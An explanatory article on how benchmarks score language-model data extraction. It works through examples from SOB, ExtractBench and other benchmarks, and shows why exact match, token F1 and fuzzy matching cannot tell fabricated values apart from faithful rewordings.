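# Separating fabricated values from faithful reformatting when scoring data extraction by language models

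## What does an extraction evaluation compare?

Data extraction is the task of filling a fixed set of named fields with values stated in a document. The document, or source, may be an invoice, a medical record, a scientific paper or a meeting transcript, and the fields may hold dates, amounts, names or identifiers. Large language models now do much of this work because they can process prose with no fixed layout and return a record that a database can store. For example, *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests five extraction tools, four of them based on language models, on collecting bandgaps (an electronic property of materials) from 200 papers. It checks their results against values that people extracted by hand.

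Checking by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators usually do it once, by writing an answer key, and a program compares every model's output with the key. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.9 hours of annotation to produce the key for 35 PDF documents, most of it spent on seven financial filings.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on a larger collection, SOB, with 5,000 text records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 image records from PDF documents and 115 audio records from meetings. Every model received all of this as text, the PDFs as character-recognition output and the meetings as human transcripts, so that skill at vision or speech recognition would not affect the ranking. All four authors work at JigsawStack, which makes Interfaze-Beta, one of the 21 models, ranked sixth overall. Three of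 them promote the model partly on its SOB score in *Interfaze* (Khurdula, Agarwal and Khemlani, 2026). The company says in Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* that it built the benchmark partly to measure its own models honestly, and it has released the data and scoring code, so outsiders can rerun the ranking. The conflict of interest is a much greater concern for the ranking than for the scoring rules, whose faults Singh and colleagues list themselves.

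### A record about two film directors

In one SOB record, the source says, in short, that Hal Ashby was an American film director and Ciro Ippolito was an Italian one. The record also includes a question, which asks whether the two men had the same nationality, and a schema, which specifies the fields the output must have and their types. This schema requires a list of directors with a name and nationality for each, a true-or-false field for whether the nationalities match, and a free-text field for the reasoning.

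The model has to answer in JSON, a text format that puts each field's name next to its value, inside braces. To show how scoring works, Singh and colleagues cut the record down to three fields about Ashby and suppose that a model returns this:

```
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "United States", "is_alive": false}
```

The answer key holds a reference value for each field (many papers call it the gold label or ground truth). Set against the key, the output looks like this:

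| Field | Reference value | Output | Identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Hal Ashby | Hal Ashby | yes |
| nationality | American | United States | no |
| is_alive | false | false | yes |

An extraction evaluation involves a source, a reference value and an output. A person judging the second row would go back to the source, find the word "American", and probably accept "United States" as a slightly clumsy way of giving the same nationality. Most scoring programs compare the output only with the reference value. SOB and ExtractBench work this way, as does *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), which is built from 995 email-style messages. For *LLMStructBench*, a language model generated the reference records first and then wrote messages to fit them, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

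The reference value therefore stands in for the source, and an annotator chose its wording. One paper in the materials-science set describes a compound as a "zero bandgap" material, and Ning and colleagues entered 0 in their key. For "about 1.13 eV" in the same paper, they entered "~ 1.13". Both choices are reasonable, but another annotator could have made different ones. Keys also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues used five random samples of 100 to estimate a residual error rate of about 3% for their text records, and they corrected the errors they found.

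The name of SOB's "Faithfulness" metric can mislead. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* describes it as how often values are based on the source, but the formula in the paper is token F1, which measures the word overlap between the output and the reference value and does not use the source.

### Exact match and Value Accuracy

Exact match is the simplest scoring rule. It accepts a value only if it equals the reference value character for character, though some versions first put both into lower case. SOB's main metric, Value Accuracy, applies exact match to every field in the key and reports the share that pass:

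Value Accuracy = (reference fields whose value the output reproduces exactly) ÷ (all reference fields)

The output about Ashby reproduces two of the three values, so its Value Accuracy is 2/3, or 0.667.

The full record has six values to compare: two names, two nationalities, the true-or-false answer and the sentence of reasoning. In Singh and colleagues' answer key, that sentence is "Hal Ashby was American, Ciro Ippolito is Italian." A model that got the other five values right but joined the two clauses with "and" would score 5/6. Order also matters because SOB gives every entry in a list a numbered address. A model that listed Ippolito before Ashby but got everything else right would fail on all four names and nationalities and score 2/6. Singh and colleagues defend the rule for receipts and speaker turns, where position carries information, but concede that it is too harsh on lists with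 no natural order.

The fraction used for Value Accuracy ignores fields that are not in the key. If a model adds a birthplace for Ashby that nobody requested and the source does not mention, and the schema tolerates extra fields, the fraction stays the same. The addition can affect Value Accuracy only through a second rule, which compares the field addresses in the output with those in the key. This comparison yields an F1 score, which falls when the output has extra addresses or lacks expected ones. For text records, an F1 below 0.95 sets Value Accuracy to zero. In the three-field record, one extra field lowers F1 to 0.857, so Value Accuracy falls to zero even if the other three values are perfect. With ten fields in the key, one extra field lowers F1 only to 0.952, so the invented birthplace does not affect Value Accuracy. It still affects two of SOB's other metrics: Structure Coverage,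 which is this F1 score reported separately, and Perfect Response, which requires the whole output to equal the key.

### Structural failure and wrong values

An output can also fail before anyone compares its values. If the model leaves off the closing brace, a program cannot parse the JSON. If it writes "no" in a field that the schema reserves for true or false, the JSON parses but breaks the schema. Both are structural failures, whatever the values are. SOB sets Value Accuracy for such a record to zero, so a correct name and nationality earn no credit. This is defensible for software that would reject the whole record anyway, but a low Value Accuracy can then come partly from bad syntax. In the SOB test, GPT-OSS-20B returned unparseable output for 659 of the 5,000 text records.

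Structure and values can fail independently. Ferguson and colleagues found that none of the models they tested produced any valid output for a financial-reporting schema of 369 fields, so their result doesn't show whether the models could find the right figures. In another of their five document types, 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate for values was only 12.5%. Tenckhoff and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. They count empty, unparseable and badly malformed outputs as failed documents, and sort the remaining differences into missing keys, missing values and wrong values.

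The remedies differ too. Many providers offer constrained decoding, which forces the output to follow the schema as the model generates it. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of structurally valid outputs rose from 0.860 to 0.956, and Value Accuracy rose from 0.237 to 0.270. Value Accuracy divided by the share of valid outputs is roughly 0.28 both before and after, so the model was about as accurate on valid outputs as before, and nearly all of the gain came from records that had previously failed on structure.

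### Why "hallucination" is too loose a word

Most papers in this field call at least some wrong values hallucinations, but they disagree on which ones. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the word's meaning changed. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source did not support, even a true one. Later writers extended it to fluent statements that are false about the world, with or without a source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues give the example of a model that has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination by the summarisation standard but correct by the standard of general question answering.

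The older usage fits extraction, because extracted values are judged against the source. A model that supplied Ashby's year of birth from memory might well be factually correct, but the two sentences would not support its answer.

Even among papers on extraction the definitions diverge. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ConstructCIE*, who extract the causes of construction accidents from official reports, count a prediction as a hallucination if it matches no string of text in the source. Ferguson and colleagues first define the term as a value absent from the source, but their scoring rule counts a hallucination only where the key is explicitly empty and the model gives a value. Singh and colleagues, in the caption to a chart, apply the word to the entire gap between the rate of valid JSON and Value Accuracy. Suppose a model gives one of three answers for Ashby's nationality. Whether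 the answer is a hallucination depends on whose rule applies:

| Rule for "hallucination" | "United States" | "French" | "Italian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not support it (summarisation research) | no | yes | yes |
| It matches no string in the source (Nguyen and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| The key is empty and the model gives a value (Ferguson and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| The JSON is valid and the value fails exact match (Singh and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |

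On this record, the string rule flags the harmless answer, "United States", because those words do not occur in the two sentences. It passes the wrong answer, "Italian", which does occur there but describes the other man. The rule makes more sense for the task Nguyen and colleagues designed it for, in which the model should copy passages word for word. They also have a separate category for text that belongs under another heading.

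Narrower terms avoid this confusion. Fabrication is information in the output that the source does not support, such as "French" for Ashby or an unsupported qualifier added to an otherwise correct value. An altered value is one that the model has changed from the source, such as "Hal Ashley" for "Hal Ashby". Loss is the omission of something that the field calls for and the source states, such as the first name when the output is only "Ashby". A misplaced value belongs to another field, row or person, such as "Italian" for Ashby when it belongs to Ippolito. All four are content errors. A faithful variant, such as "United States", differs from the reference value in format or wording but has the same content.

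Exact match gives all of them the same mark. If the model had answered "French", the three-field record would still have scored two out of three, or 0.667, just as it did with "United States". Singh and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix that compares real examples of value errors and harmless rewordings, but their published Value Accuracy figures do not separate the two. When a field fails, readers cannot tell from the mark alone whether the model invented the value or wrote a correct one differently.

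## Which differences from the reference value are errors?

An appendix to the Structured Output Benchmark lists seven outputs that fitted their schema but failed exact match. Singh and colleagues call four of them genuine errors, meaning fabrication or lost information that any downstream system would treat as wrong. They describe the other three as mismatches of format or phrasing.

| Field (source) | Reference value | Output | Verdict in the appendix | Class |
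|---|---|---|---|---|
| occupations (text) | "country music artist", "composer" | "American country music artist", "composer" | error | fabrication |
| target_market_age (audio) | "15 to 35 years" | "25 to 35" | error | altered value |
| project_name (image) | "ISITEK Project" | "ISITEK" | error | loss, or a short name |
| processing_speed (audio) | "around 30 minutes" | "A bit more than real time" | error | loss |
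| isbn (image) | "ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3" | "978-1-118-90210-3" | faithful | faithful variant |
| data_deadline (audio) | "December 1st" | "First of December" | faithful | faithful variant |
| evaluation_scale (audio) | "1 (extremely true) to 7 (not true at all)" | "Scale of one to seven" | partly faithful | faithful variant and loss |

The first output adds "American" to a musician's occupation. Singh and colleagues report that the word does not occur in the source text, so it is a fabrication even if the musician was American. In the age range, the model changed the lower bound from 15 to 25, and a marketing team that relied on the output would leave out everyone from 15 to 24. The same output also drops the word "years", which is harmless in a field named "target_market_age".

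The processing-speed pair is less clear than the verdict suggests. The output omits the figure of 30 minutes that someone gave in the meeting. "A bit more than real time" means that processing takes slightly longer than the recording lasts, so a reader can't convert it to minutes without knowing the recording's length. Singh and colleagues do not say whether anyone in the meeting used that phrase. If someone did, the model extracted the vaguer of two true answers, though a ratio arguably suits a field called "processing_speed" better than a duration does. If nobody did, the output may be a fabrication as well as an omission.

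The ISBN and the deadline are the two clear cases of faithful reformatting, because the number identifies the same book with or without its label and both dates are the same day.

An assessor has to compare a mismatched value with what the source states for that field to decide whether it is a faithful variant, a loss, an alteration, a misplaced value or a fabrication. One output can belong to several of these classes, so the assessor should judge each part of the value separately. Alteration and fabrication can be hard to tell apart. If the source states "15 to 35", an output of "25 to 35" looks like a damaged copy because it keeps the upper bound, but with "40 to 60" nobody could tell whether the model had garbled the range or made one up. Both outputs are wrong, so the distinction helps to find the cause but hardly affects the score.

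Ringwald and colleagues (2025), in *Kastor*, arrived at similar classes from a different task. They trained small language models to extract names, dates and other facts about people from the abstracts in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and had an annotator sort the wrong outputs. Their "wrong value" is in the text but belongs to another property, and their "incomplete context error" gives only part of a name. They also distinguish an invented value from an "abusive completion", in which the model adds plausible but unsupported material to something from the text, such as giving a full date when the abstract gives only the year. "American country music artist" has the same structure. Unlike Singh and colleagues, they list small typographic differences, such as a capital letter or a missing space, as errors.

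These classes have different consequences. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a fabrication puts false information into a pipeline, while an omission removes true information. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, include such differences in the score for document parsing, the related task of turning a page into text and tables. They call an error critical if it can mislead a reader, as a wrong value in a form can, and major if it leaves a visible gap. A critical error must lower the score by at least ten points out of 100 and a major one by at least five, while a harmless change of representation must not lower it at all. They say that these levels are expert judgment and that users may set others. They treat a gap more leniently because it is visible, but this reason applies only when a whole value is missing. A partial value such as "Scale of one to seven" looks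 complete, so a reader has no reason to check it.

### Matching the reference and having support in the source

Whether an output matches the reference value and whether the source supports it are separate matters, and the two can come apart in both directions:

| | The source supports the output | The source does not support the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output matches the reference value** | Correct value | Wrong reference value, which the model repeats |
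| **Output differs from the reference value** | Faithful variant, loss or misplaced value; or a correct value set against a wrong or incomplete reference | Fabrication or altered value |

The model deserves credit when its output matches the reference value and the source supports it. When neither is true, as with "American" and "25 to 35", exact match correctly scores the output as wrong. The score is misleading when the output matches the reference value without support from the source, or when the source supports an output that doesn't match.

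A model that matches a wrong reference value gets credit for an error. Such a match is unlikely by chance, but it can easily happen if a model helped write the reference values. For SOB's text records, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference values and a human reviewer accepted or edited them. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the 21 models tested. If the reviewer missed a mistake in a draft, Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably more likely than the other models to repeat it and get the point. Singh and colleagues do not measure this effect.

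Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) had this danger in mind when they built the key for their benchmark, which is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated to the one by Ferguson and colleagues. For most real documents, they ran extraction systems from different model families, because systems from the same family share mistakes, and provisionally accepted a value only if all the systems agreed. A reviewer resolved disagreements by checking the page. This makes a shared mistake less likely, but a mistake that every system makes would still enter the key without review.

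The lower left cell is the most mixed. It contains faithful variants such as "First of December", but also "ISITEK" and "Scale of one to seven", because the source supports everything those outputs do say. It also contains correct answers where the key is wrong. *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) reports that many apparent model errors in public extraction benchmarks, including one of lease contracts and one of personal data, were mistakes in the key. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which makes the tool they used to find the mistakes. They give examples but no error rate for each benchmark, so their post shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

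Ringwald and colleagues checked every value that their models produced but the reference lacked, using a test set they had already corrected once. For the model trained on corrected data, an average of 70 such values per training run were relevant facts missing from the reference, and 33 were errors. About two thirds of the "false positives" were therefore correct. One annotator made all these judgments. The references came from a database known to be incomplete, so the proportion would probably be lower with references that people wrote specifically for scoring.

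### Why support in the source is not enough

Checking values against the source instead of the key would accept the ISBN and flag "American". But it would also accept a value that is copied exactly from the document and is still the wrong answer because it belongs somewhere else.

*Demystifying Funding* (2026) documents such cases well. The researchers used a language model to extract award sizes, durations and funding percentages from calls for UK research proposals, then classified all 60 errors of their best configuration. In 47 of them, the answer key was empty and the model gave a value anyway. Seventeen of those values were correct for a different field, such as the maximum duration given in place of the minimum. The researchers classed the other 30 as hallucinations, though one appeared elsewhere in the text and three came from the document's metadata table. A check only for whether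 the value occurs anywhere in the document, including the metadata table, would have passed 21 of the 47.

Tables are prone to this kind of error. Zhang and colleagues note that a system can read every cell of a complex table correctly and still assemble the cells into the wrong structure, for example when a merged header leads it to attach values to the wrong column. Dense forms carry a similar risk because they contain many dates, amounts and identifiers that share a format, and any of them would look plausible in the wrong field.

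A value therefore counts as supported only if the source supports it for that field and that person or item. This test depends on how the field is defined, and sometimes the definition is at fault. In *Demystifying Funding*, four of the misplaced values were a call's total budget given as the maximum award. Many of these calls say that applicants can apply for a share of up to the total. The researchers concede that this wording would allow one applicant to receive everything, although this does not happen in practice, so a model's literal reading of it is defensible. Goh and Mueller found a similar problem in a financial dataset with one field for locations and another for geopolitical entities. Annotators had used these inconsistently, so countries had no consistent correct field, and Goh and Mueller merged the two fields.

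### Hard cases

"ISITEK" for "ISITEK Project" is the least convincing of the four errors in SOB's appendix. Singh and colleagues call it a partial extraction because the source included the word "Project", but they accept the ISBN output, which also omits part of the reference value. In both cases the missing word appears in the field name, "project_name" or "isbn". The best argument for treating them differently is that "ISBN:" is a label in front of a number, while "Project" may be part of a proper name, as in "Manhattan Project". That depends on how the document uses the name. If it also calls the project "ISITEK", the output is a short name for the same thing. If the field asks for the full title as printed, the output loses a small part of it. Any downstream system is unlikely to treat the output as wrong, which is the standard Singh and colleagues set for this group.

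The extracted evaluation scale, "Scale of one to seven", differs from the reference value in two ways. Writing "one to seven" for "1 to 7" is a harmless variant, but dropping the labels loses the direction of the scale, which is more serious than the output's place among the faithful ones implies. On this scale 1 means "extremely true" and 7 means "not true at all", the reverse of what many readers would assume. A reader who had only "Scale of one to seven" and saw an average of 6.2 might take it for strong agreement when it means strong disagreement. So only two of the three outputs in the second group are free of content errors, and one of the four in the first group may be. A scorer that gives each value a single label cannot record both the variant and the loss.

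Dropping a trailing zero can change the precision a number implies. Suppose a laboratory report gives a purity of 85.0% and the output is "85%". By the usual convention in measurement, 85.0 means a result between 84.95 and 85.05, while 85 means one between 84.5 and 85.5, so the output understates how exact the measurement was. A chemist may consider that a change in content, but if the figure came from a customer survey, it would only be a change in format to a reader who wants to know roughly how many customers were satisfied. If the schema gives the field a numeric type, the difference usually disappears, because most software reads 85.0 and 85 as the same number.

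Published scoring rules accept dropped trailing zeros but differ on rounding. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis by AI agents, ignores trailing zeros unless the task requires fixed formatting, so 25.76 passes for 25.7600. It rejects 0.12 for 0.125 because the numeric value has changed. *FAITH* (2025), which tests whether models state financial figures correctly, rounds both numbers to the coarser of their two precisions before comparing them. It would therefore accept "85%" for 85.4%, which *LongDS-Bench* would reject. The instructions in *Demystifying Funding* require the model to round percentages to the nearest integer and omit the percent sign, so "85" is the only right answer for 85.4%, and "85.0%" breaks the instructions.

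Units can change what a number measures. *Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), a comparison of scoring rules on product listings, counts "16.9 fl oz" as correct where the key has "16.9 oz". A fluid ounce measures volume, while an ounce on its own usually measures weight. For a bottle of water, the output is probably better than the key, since 16.9 US fluid ounces is half a litre, a standard bottle size. For a jar of honey, the two units would give different quantities, because honey is much denser than water. If the listing says "fl oz", the model copied it and the key is imprecise. If the listing says only "oz" and the product is sold by weight, the model has altered the value. The output and the key are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show whether the model made an error.

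### The dispute over added qualifiers

A qualifier is a word that narrows a value, such as "American" in front of "country music artist". Singh and colleagues treat "American" here as a fabrication. Dwivedi and Soni count outputs as correct when they add words to the reference value: "Matte Black" where the key has "Black", "100% cotton" for "Cotton", "Purple and silver" for "Purple" and "Mesh and synthetic" for "Mesh". They argue that keys tend to record one short value per attribute, while language models return fuller values that also appear in the product text. Their matching rule accepts any output that contains the reference value, so it would accept "American country music artist" too.

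The disagreement is partly about facts that the strings do not contain. Dwivedi and Soni inspected 50 accepted outputs by hand and judged all of them correct, so "Matte Black" may well be what the listing said. Singh and colleagues found that "American" was not in their source. Both verdicts can be right. The following invented product texts show how far the verdict on a single pair can move when the reference value is always "Black" and the output is always "Matte Black":

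| Product text | What the field asks for | Verdict on "Matte Black" |
|---|---|---|
| "Phone case in matte black" | Colour as the seller words it | Correct; the reference value is incomplete |
| "Phone case in matte black" | One basic colour from a fixed list | Content supported, but in a form the field does not allow |
| "Phone case in black" | Colour as the seller words it | Fabrication of "matte" |
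| "Black phone case with matte screen film" | Colour of the case | "Matte" is misplaced |

Ringwald and colleagues distinguish the two main possibilities. An abusive completion adds words that the text does not support, and a "larger context error" returns a longer stretch of the text than the reference value. They count both as errors, since the shorter form in their reference may be deliberate. But for a user, an abusive completion puts a false or unverified claim into the database, while a larger context error gives more true detail than the field was meant to hold.

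In some of the product examples, an invented qualifier could do real damage. "Cotton" may describe a blend, but "100% cotton" is a claim about composition that a buyer can hold the seller to, so adding "100%" is harmless only if the listing includes it.

The other half of the disagreement is about what the field is for. *Using LLMs for the Extraction and Normalization of Product Attribute Values* (Brinkmann, Baumann and Bizer, 2024) provides two answer keys for the same 565 product offers. The first holds values exactly as they appear in the title or description, and an annotator checked that each is a substring of the text. The second holds values converted to a standard form for search filters and comparison tables. A model that returns "Neon Lime Green" for one colour is right under the first key but wrong under the second, which has "Green". The conversion deliberately removes detail,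 reducing the number of distinct values from 2,011 to 1,244.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of how vision-language models represent images, takes the same approach to colour labels. It merges "light yellow" and "bright yellow" into "yellow", treating a shade as a case of its base colour. The benchmark also has separate "light" and "dark" attributes, which preserve some of the information lost in the merging. A record loses no information when one field omits a qualifier that another field records.

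A fuller answer that the source supports can also be an error if the field's definition is narrower. One of the four prompts that Dwivedi and Soni tested defines colour as "The primary color of the product". Under that definition, "Purple and silver" gives one colour too many, even if the product is partly silver. The other three prompts do not include the definition, so a model given one of them has no reason to leave out silver. "Mesh and synthetic" has the same problem, because the prompt with definitions also limits the material to the primary one. Dwivedi and Soni do not say which prompt produced these pairs, so readers cannot tell whether the models failed to follow an instruction or never received it.

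The two benchmarks' rules for qualifiers do not really conflict. A qualifier is acceptable if the source applies it to the right thing and the field allows it. Comparing the output with the reference value cannot show whether either condition is met.

### The case for strict format

Some fields, such as identifiers, allow little or no rewording because every character may matter. Brinkmann and colleagues standardise the product code "CTW-4M(208)" to "CTW4M208", which works if every code in the catalogue stays distinct without punctuation. In a catalogue with parts numbered 1-11 and 11-1, the same step would turn both into 111. Ferguson and colleagues therefore use exact match for identifiers and codes, though their benchmark allows looser comparison for other kinds of field.

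Changing "30 days" to "one month" in a legal document can also change a deadline, although it is a fair paraphrase in ordinary speech. In a year without a leap day, 30 days from 31 January is 2 March, while one month from that date would usually end on 28 February. A tenant who relied on the wrong version could miss a deadline or wrongly believe they had missed it.

The broadest argument for counting format differences as errors is that software reading the extracted records needs each field's value in a particular form. If one record has "December 1st" and the next has "First of December", a search for either will miss the other, and sorting by date will fail. Interfaze defends exact match on these grounds, describing Value Accuracy as the share of fields that a downstream system can trust without human review. On this view, a value in the wrong format deserves no credit because it is useless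 until somebody fixes it.

The argument holds only if the reference value is in the form the software needs, and SOB's examples give reason to doubt that. A library catalogue that expects a bare ISBN would accept the model's "978-1-118-90210-3" but might reject the reference value, which has an "ISBN:" prefix. "December 1st" is no easier for a database to sort than "First of December". Those reference values follow the wording of the page or transcript, so an exact match shows that the model reproduced that wording, but not that a program could use the result.

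Strict scoring is fair only if the field's description makes clear what answer is expected. Zhang and colleagues allow no numeric tolerance and use no model to judge equivalence, so they revised their schema to meet that condition. When their extraction systems disagreed about a value, they checked whether more than one reading was defensible. If so, they tightened the field's description, adding format requirements, alternative names or warnings about similar values, and ran the systems again until the answers converged. They also convert dates to a standard form and collapse extra spaces before comparing. With these steps, an answer in another form is much more clearly the model's error. LlamaIndex published both this work and, four months later, the more tolerant *ParseBench-2*, and Zhang co-wrote both. The two approaches are compatible, since a benchmark can reject a wrong form where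 the field's description prescribes one and accept differences where no form is prescribed.

When a column is not clearly defined, a strict rule can reject an answer at least as good as the one in the key. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes a column defined only as a country's "GNP growth rate". An AI agent calculated it as a fraction (0.0441, for example), while the key used percentages (4.41). The agent's figures failed for all 178 countries with a value, but all 178 matched the key once multiplied by 100. The benchmark's reviewers argue that "rate" fits a fraction at least as well as a percentage. Format still matters, because the meaning of a number without a unit depends on the agreed format. A program written for percentages would treat 0.0441 as growth of 0.0441%.

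An overly strict format can cause a content error. If the schema for "data_deadline" required a full date with a year, and the meeting's participants mentioned only "December 1st", the model would have to find the year elsewhere, leave the field empty or make up a year. A made-up year would satisfy the schema but would be the kind of abusive completion that Ringwald and colleagues describe.

The argument for strict scoring barely applies to free text, which has no single correct wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports a test on clinical dictations in which the answer key contained 12 descriptions of pain and none of the model's many attempts matched one exactly. The researchers attribute this to small differences in phrasing or format. Some of the model's descriptions may also have been wrong, but a score of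 zero doesn't distinguish wrong descriptions from reworded ones.

Breaking a stated format is still a fault, and the evaluator can record it separately from errors in content. For example, a field might ask for a date as year, month and day when the source gives 1 December 2026. If one model returns "First of December 2026", the date is correct and a short program can convert it to the required format. If another returns "2026-12-11", the format is correct but the date is wrong, and nobody can fix it without going back to the source. Exact match gives both answers zero. With separate scores for format and content, a user who needs the stated format can still reject both, while a user who can convert dates can see that the first model did better.

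*WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test in which models select pieces of evidence by identifier, applies this separation to whole responses. In its second round, 26 of 40 responses were valid JSON as they stood. Another nine had valid JSON inside other text, and a program could still read the selections directly from four of the remaining five. The researchers scored 37 responses for content and reported format compliance separately. Accepting only clean JSON would have given 14 responses a score of zero.

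The researchers handled the last three less well. One had selections that could not be read as valid identifiers, so leaving it out of the content score is reasonable. The other two were readable but named evidence that did not exist, S207 and S146. The researchers excluded these as well, instead of scoring them as zero. An identifier that matches nothing in the source is a fabrication even if the JSON around it is well formed, and it should count as an error in the content score.

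## Why can exact match and text similarity not tell them apart?

Exact match marks all seven outputs in SOB's appendix wrong. They still fail under the slightly more lenient match that *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a paper on a dataset for extraction to a schema, recommends, which ignores capitalization, extra spaces and surrounding punctuation.

The usual alternative is to measure how similar the output is to the reference value, in the hope that faithful variants score higher than errors. The table shows two common measures for the seven pairs, token F1 as defined by Singh and colleagues and fuzzy matching with the formula given by Dwivedi and Soni.

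| Reference value | Output | Class | Exact match | Token F1 | Fuzzy score | Passes at 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| country music artist | American country music artist | fabrication | fail | 0.857 | 100 | yes |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | altered value | fail | 0.571 | 87.5 | yes |
| ISITEK Project | ISITEK | loss, or a short name | fail | 0.667 | 100 | yes |
| around 30 minutes | A bit more than real time | loss | fail | 0 | 12 | no |
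| ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3 | 978-1-118-90210-3 | faithful variant | fail | 0.667 | 100 | yes |
| December 1st | First of December | faithful variant | fail | 0.4 | 33 | no |
| 1 (extremely true) to 7 (not true at all) | Scale of one to seven | faithful variant and loss | fail | 0.143 | 29 | no |

### Token F1

Token F1 measures how many words two strings share:

Token F1 = 2 × (shared words) ÷ (words in the reference value + words in the output)

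SOB lowercases both strings and removes articles and punctuation before counting words. The musician's occupation has three words in the key and four in the output, with three in common, so the score is 6/7, or 0.857. The fabricated occupation gets the highest score in the table.

The shortened project name ties with the harmless ISBN because each output keeps one of the reference value's two words. (If the program replaces hyphens with spaces instead of deleting them, the ISBN splits into five words and scores 0.909.) The faithful date gets only 0.4, less than the altered age range, because the program treats "1st" and "first" as unrelated words. The four errors average 0.52, while the three outputs that SOB's appendix treats as faithful average 0.40. A pass mark low enough to accept the date, 0.4 or lower, would also accept three of the four errors.

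Removing punctuation can also make different numbers match. Without the decimal point and percent sign, "1.5%" and "15%" both become "15", so the wrong value gets a perfect score. Removing minus signs can likewise make a loss match a profit of the same size.

A model can add an invented word to a field and still get a token F1 of 0.857, so a high average doesn't show that the model invented little, even though SOB calls that average "Faithfulness". Replacing "American" with "United States" scores zero, the same as replacing it with "French". "American film director" scores 0.5 against "American" under Singh and colleagues' formula, although they expect it to score high.

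The same ambiguity affects the published averages. On the meeting transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a Value Accuracy of 0.237 and a Faithfulness of 0.464. The difference is credit for values that fail exact match but share words with the key. Readers cannot tell how much of that credit went to answers like "First of December" and how much to answers like "25 to 35".

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* scores text fields with BLEU, a related measure that also counts matching runs of words. It recommends reporting BLEU as a rough upper bound on how many values are right, and exact match as a strict lower bound. But both measures can miss correct answers that use different words, so the true number can be above the upper bound. For example, "United States" scores zero on both measures when compared with "American", because the two share no words.

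### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching compares characters instead of words. The version that Dwivedi and Soni use, called the partial ratio, looks for the part of the longer string that best matches the shorter one:

similarity = the highest value of (1 − L(s, t) ÷ length of s) × 100

Here *s* is the shorter string and *t* is any substring of the longer string that has the same length as *s*. L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. A value passes if its similarity is at least 80.

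For the age range, *s* is "25 to 35", which has eight characters, and its closest match in the reference value is "15 to 35". One character differs, so the similarity is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, and the altered value passes. For the deadline, *s* is "December 1st", which has 12 characters. Its closest match in "First of December" is " of December", which is eight edits away, so the similarity is 33% and the correct date fails. Fuzzy matching passes three of the four errors and one of the three outputs in the faithful group.

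No other threshold would fix this. Raising it to 90 would exclude "25 to 35" but keep "American country music artist", because the formula gives 100 whenever one string contains the other. It also gives 100 when comparing "not approved" with "approved".

One wrong character lowers the similarity score by 100 divided by the length of the string, so longer values lose fewer points. At a threshold of 80, any value of five or more characters can still pass with one wrong character. "12 May 2018" scores 91 against "12 May 2019", and an ISBN with one wrong digit scores 96 if it keeps the "ISBN:" label.

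RapidFuzz, the library Dwivedi and Soni used, calculates the score slightly differently from the study's printed formula. According to its documentation, the score is based only on insertions and deletions. The library's code, which the Linux distribution Debian publishes as *fuzz_impl.hpp*, also scores shorter pieces from the start and end of the longer string. This is why Dwivedi and Soni list "16.9 fl oz" against "16.9 oz" at 83, as the code does, although the printed formula gives 71.

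This difference changes the deadline's score. The code can compare "December 1st" with only "December" from "First of December". That takes four deletions across 20 characters, so the date scores 80 and passes. But "Fifth of December" would also score 80, because the code matches only the month. Comparing shorter pieces also lets more errors pass. Under the printed formula, "2018" against "2019" scores 75 and fails, but the code compares only "201" from "2018" with "2019", so the wrong year scores 86 and passes.

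In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff and colleagues replace a single cut-off with partial credit in proportion to the Levenshtein similarity of two strings, and penalize very different strings. If similarity is one minus the distance divided by the longer length, the invented "American" scores 0.69, the altered age range 0.50 and the faithful date 0.24. Partial credit makes each scoring error smaller, but the invented and altered values still score higher than the faithful one.

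All of these measures count how much text differs, which has little to do with how much the meaning changes. Only one digit differs between "15" and "25", and one short word turns an approval into a refusal. "December 1st" and "First of December" are the same date but differ in most of their characters. To score them correctly, a program has to treat "1st" and "first" as the same number and ignore the order of day and month in this case.

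### Embeddings and changed numbers

Embedding models could supply some of that knowledge. They turn a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Evaluators usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore, a related measure, pairs each word or word fragment in one text with the most similar one in the other and averages the similarities. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that BERTScore may work better than fuzzy matching. In principle, either cosine similarity or BERTScore could identify "United States" as a rewording of "American".

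Both methods handle numbers poorly. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, tested BERTScore on 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and company filings, changing one number at a time. BERTScore gives "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" a similarity of 0.97 to the same sentence with 20%. It also rates a 4% increase as closer to 40% (0.976) than to 3.56% (0.964). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way the underlying model splits numbers, since "3.56" becomes three pieces, while "4" and "40" are single pieces that look alike.

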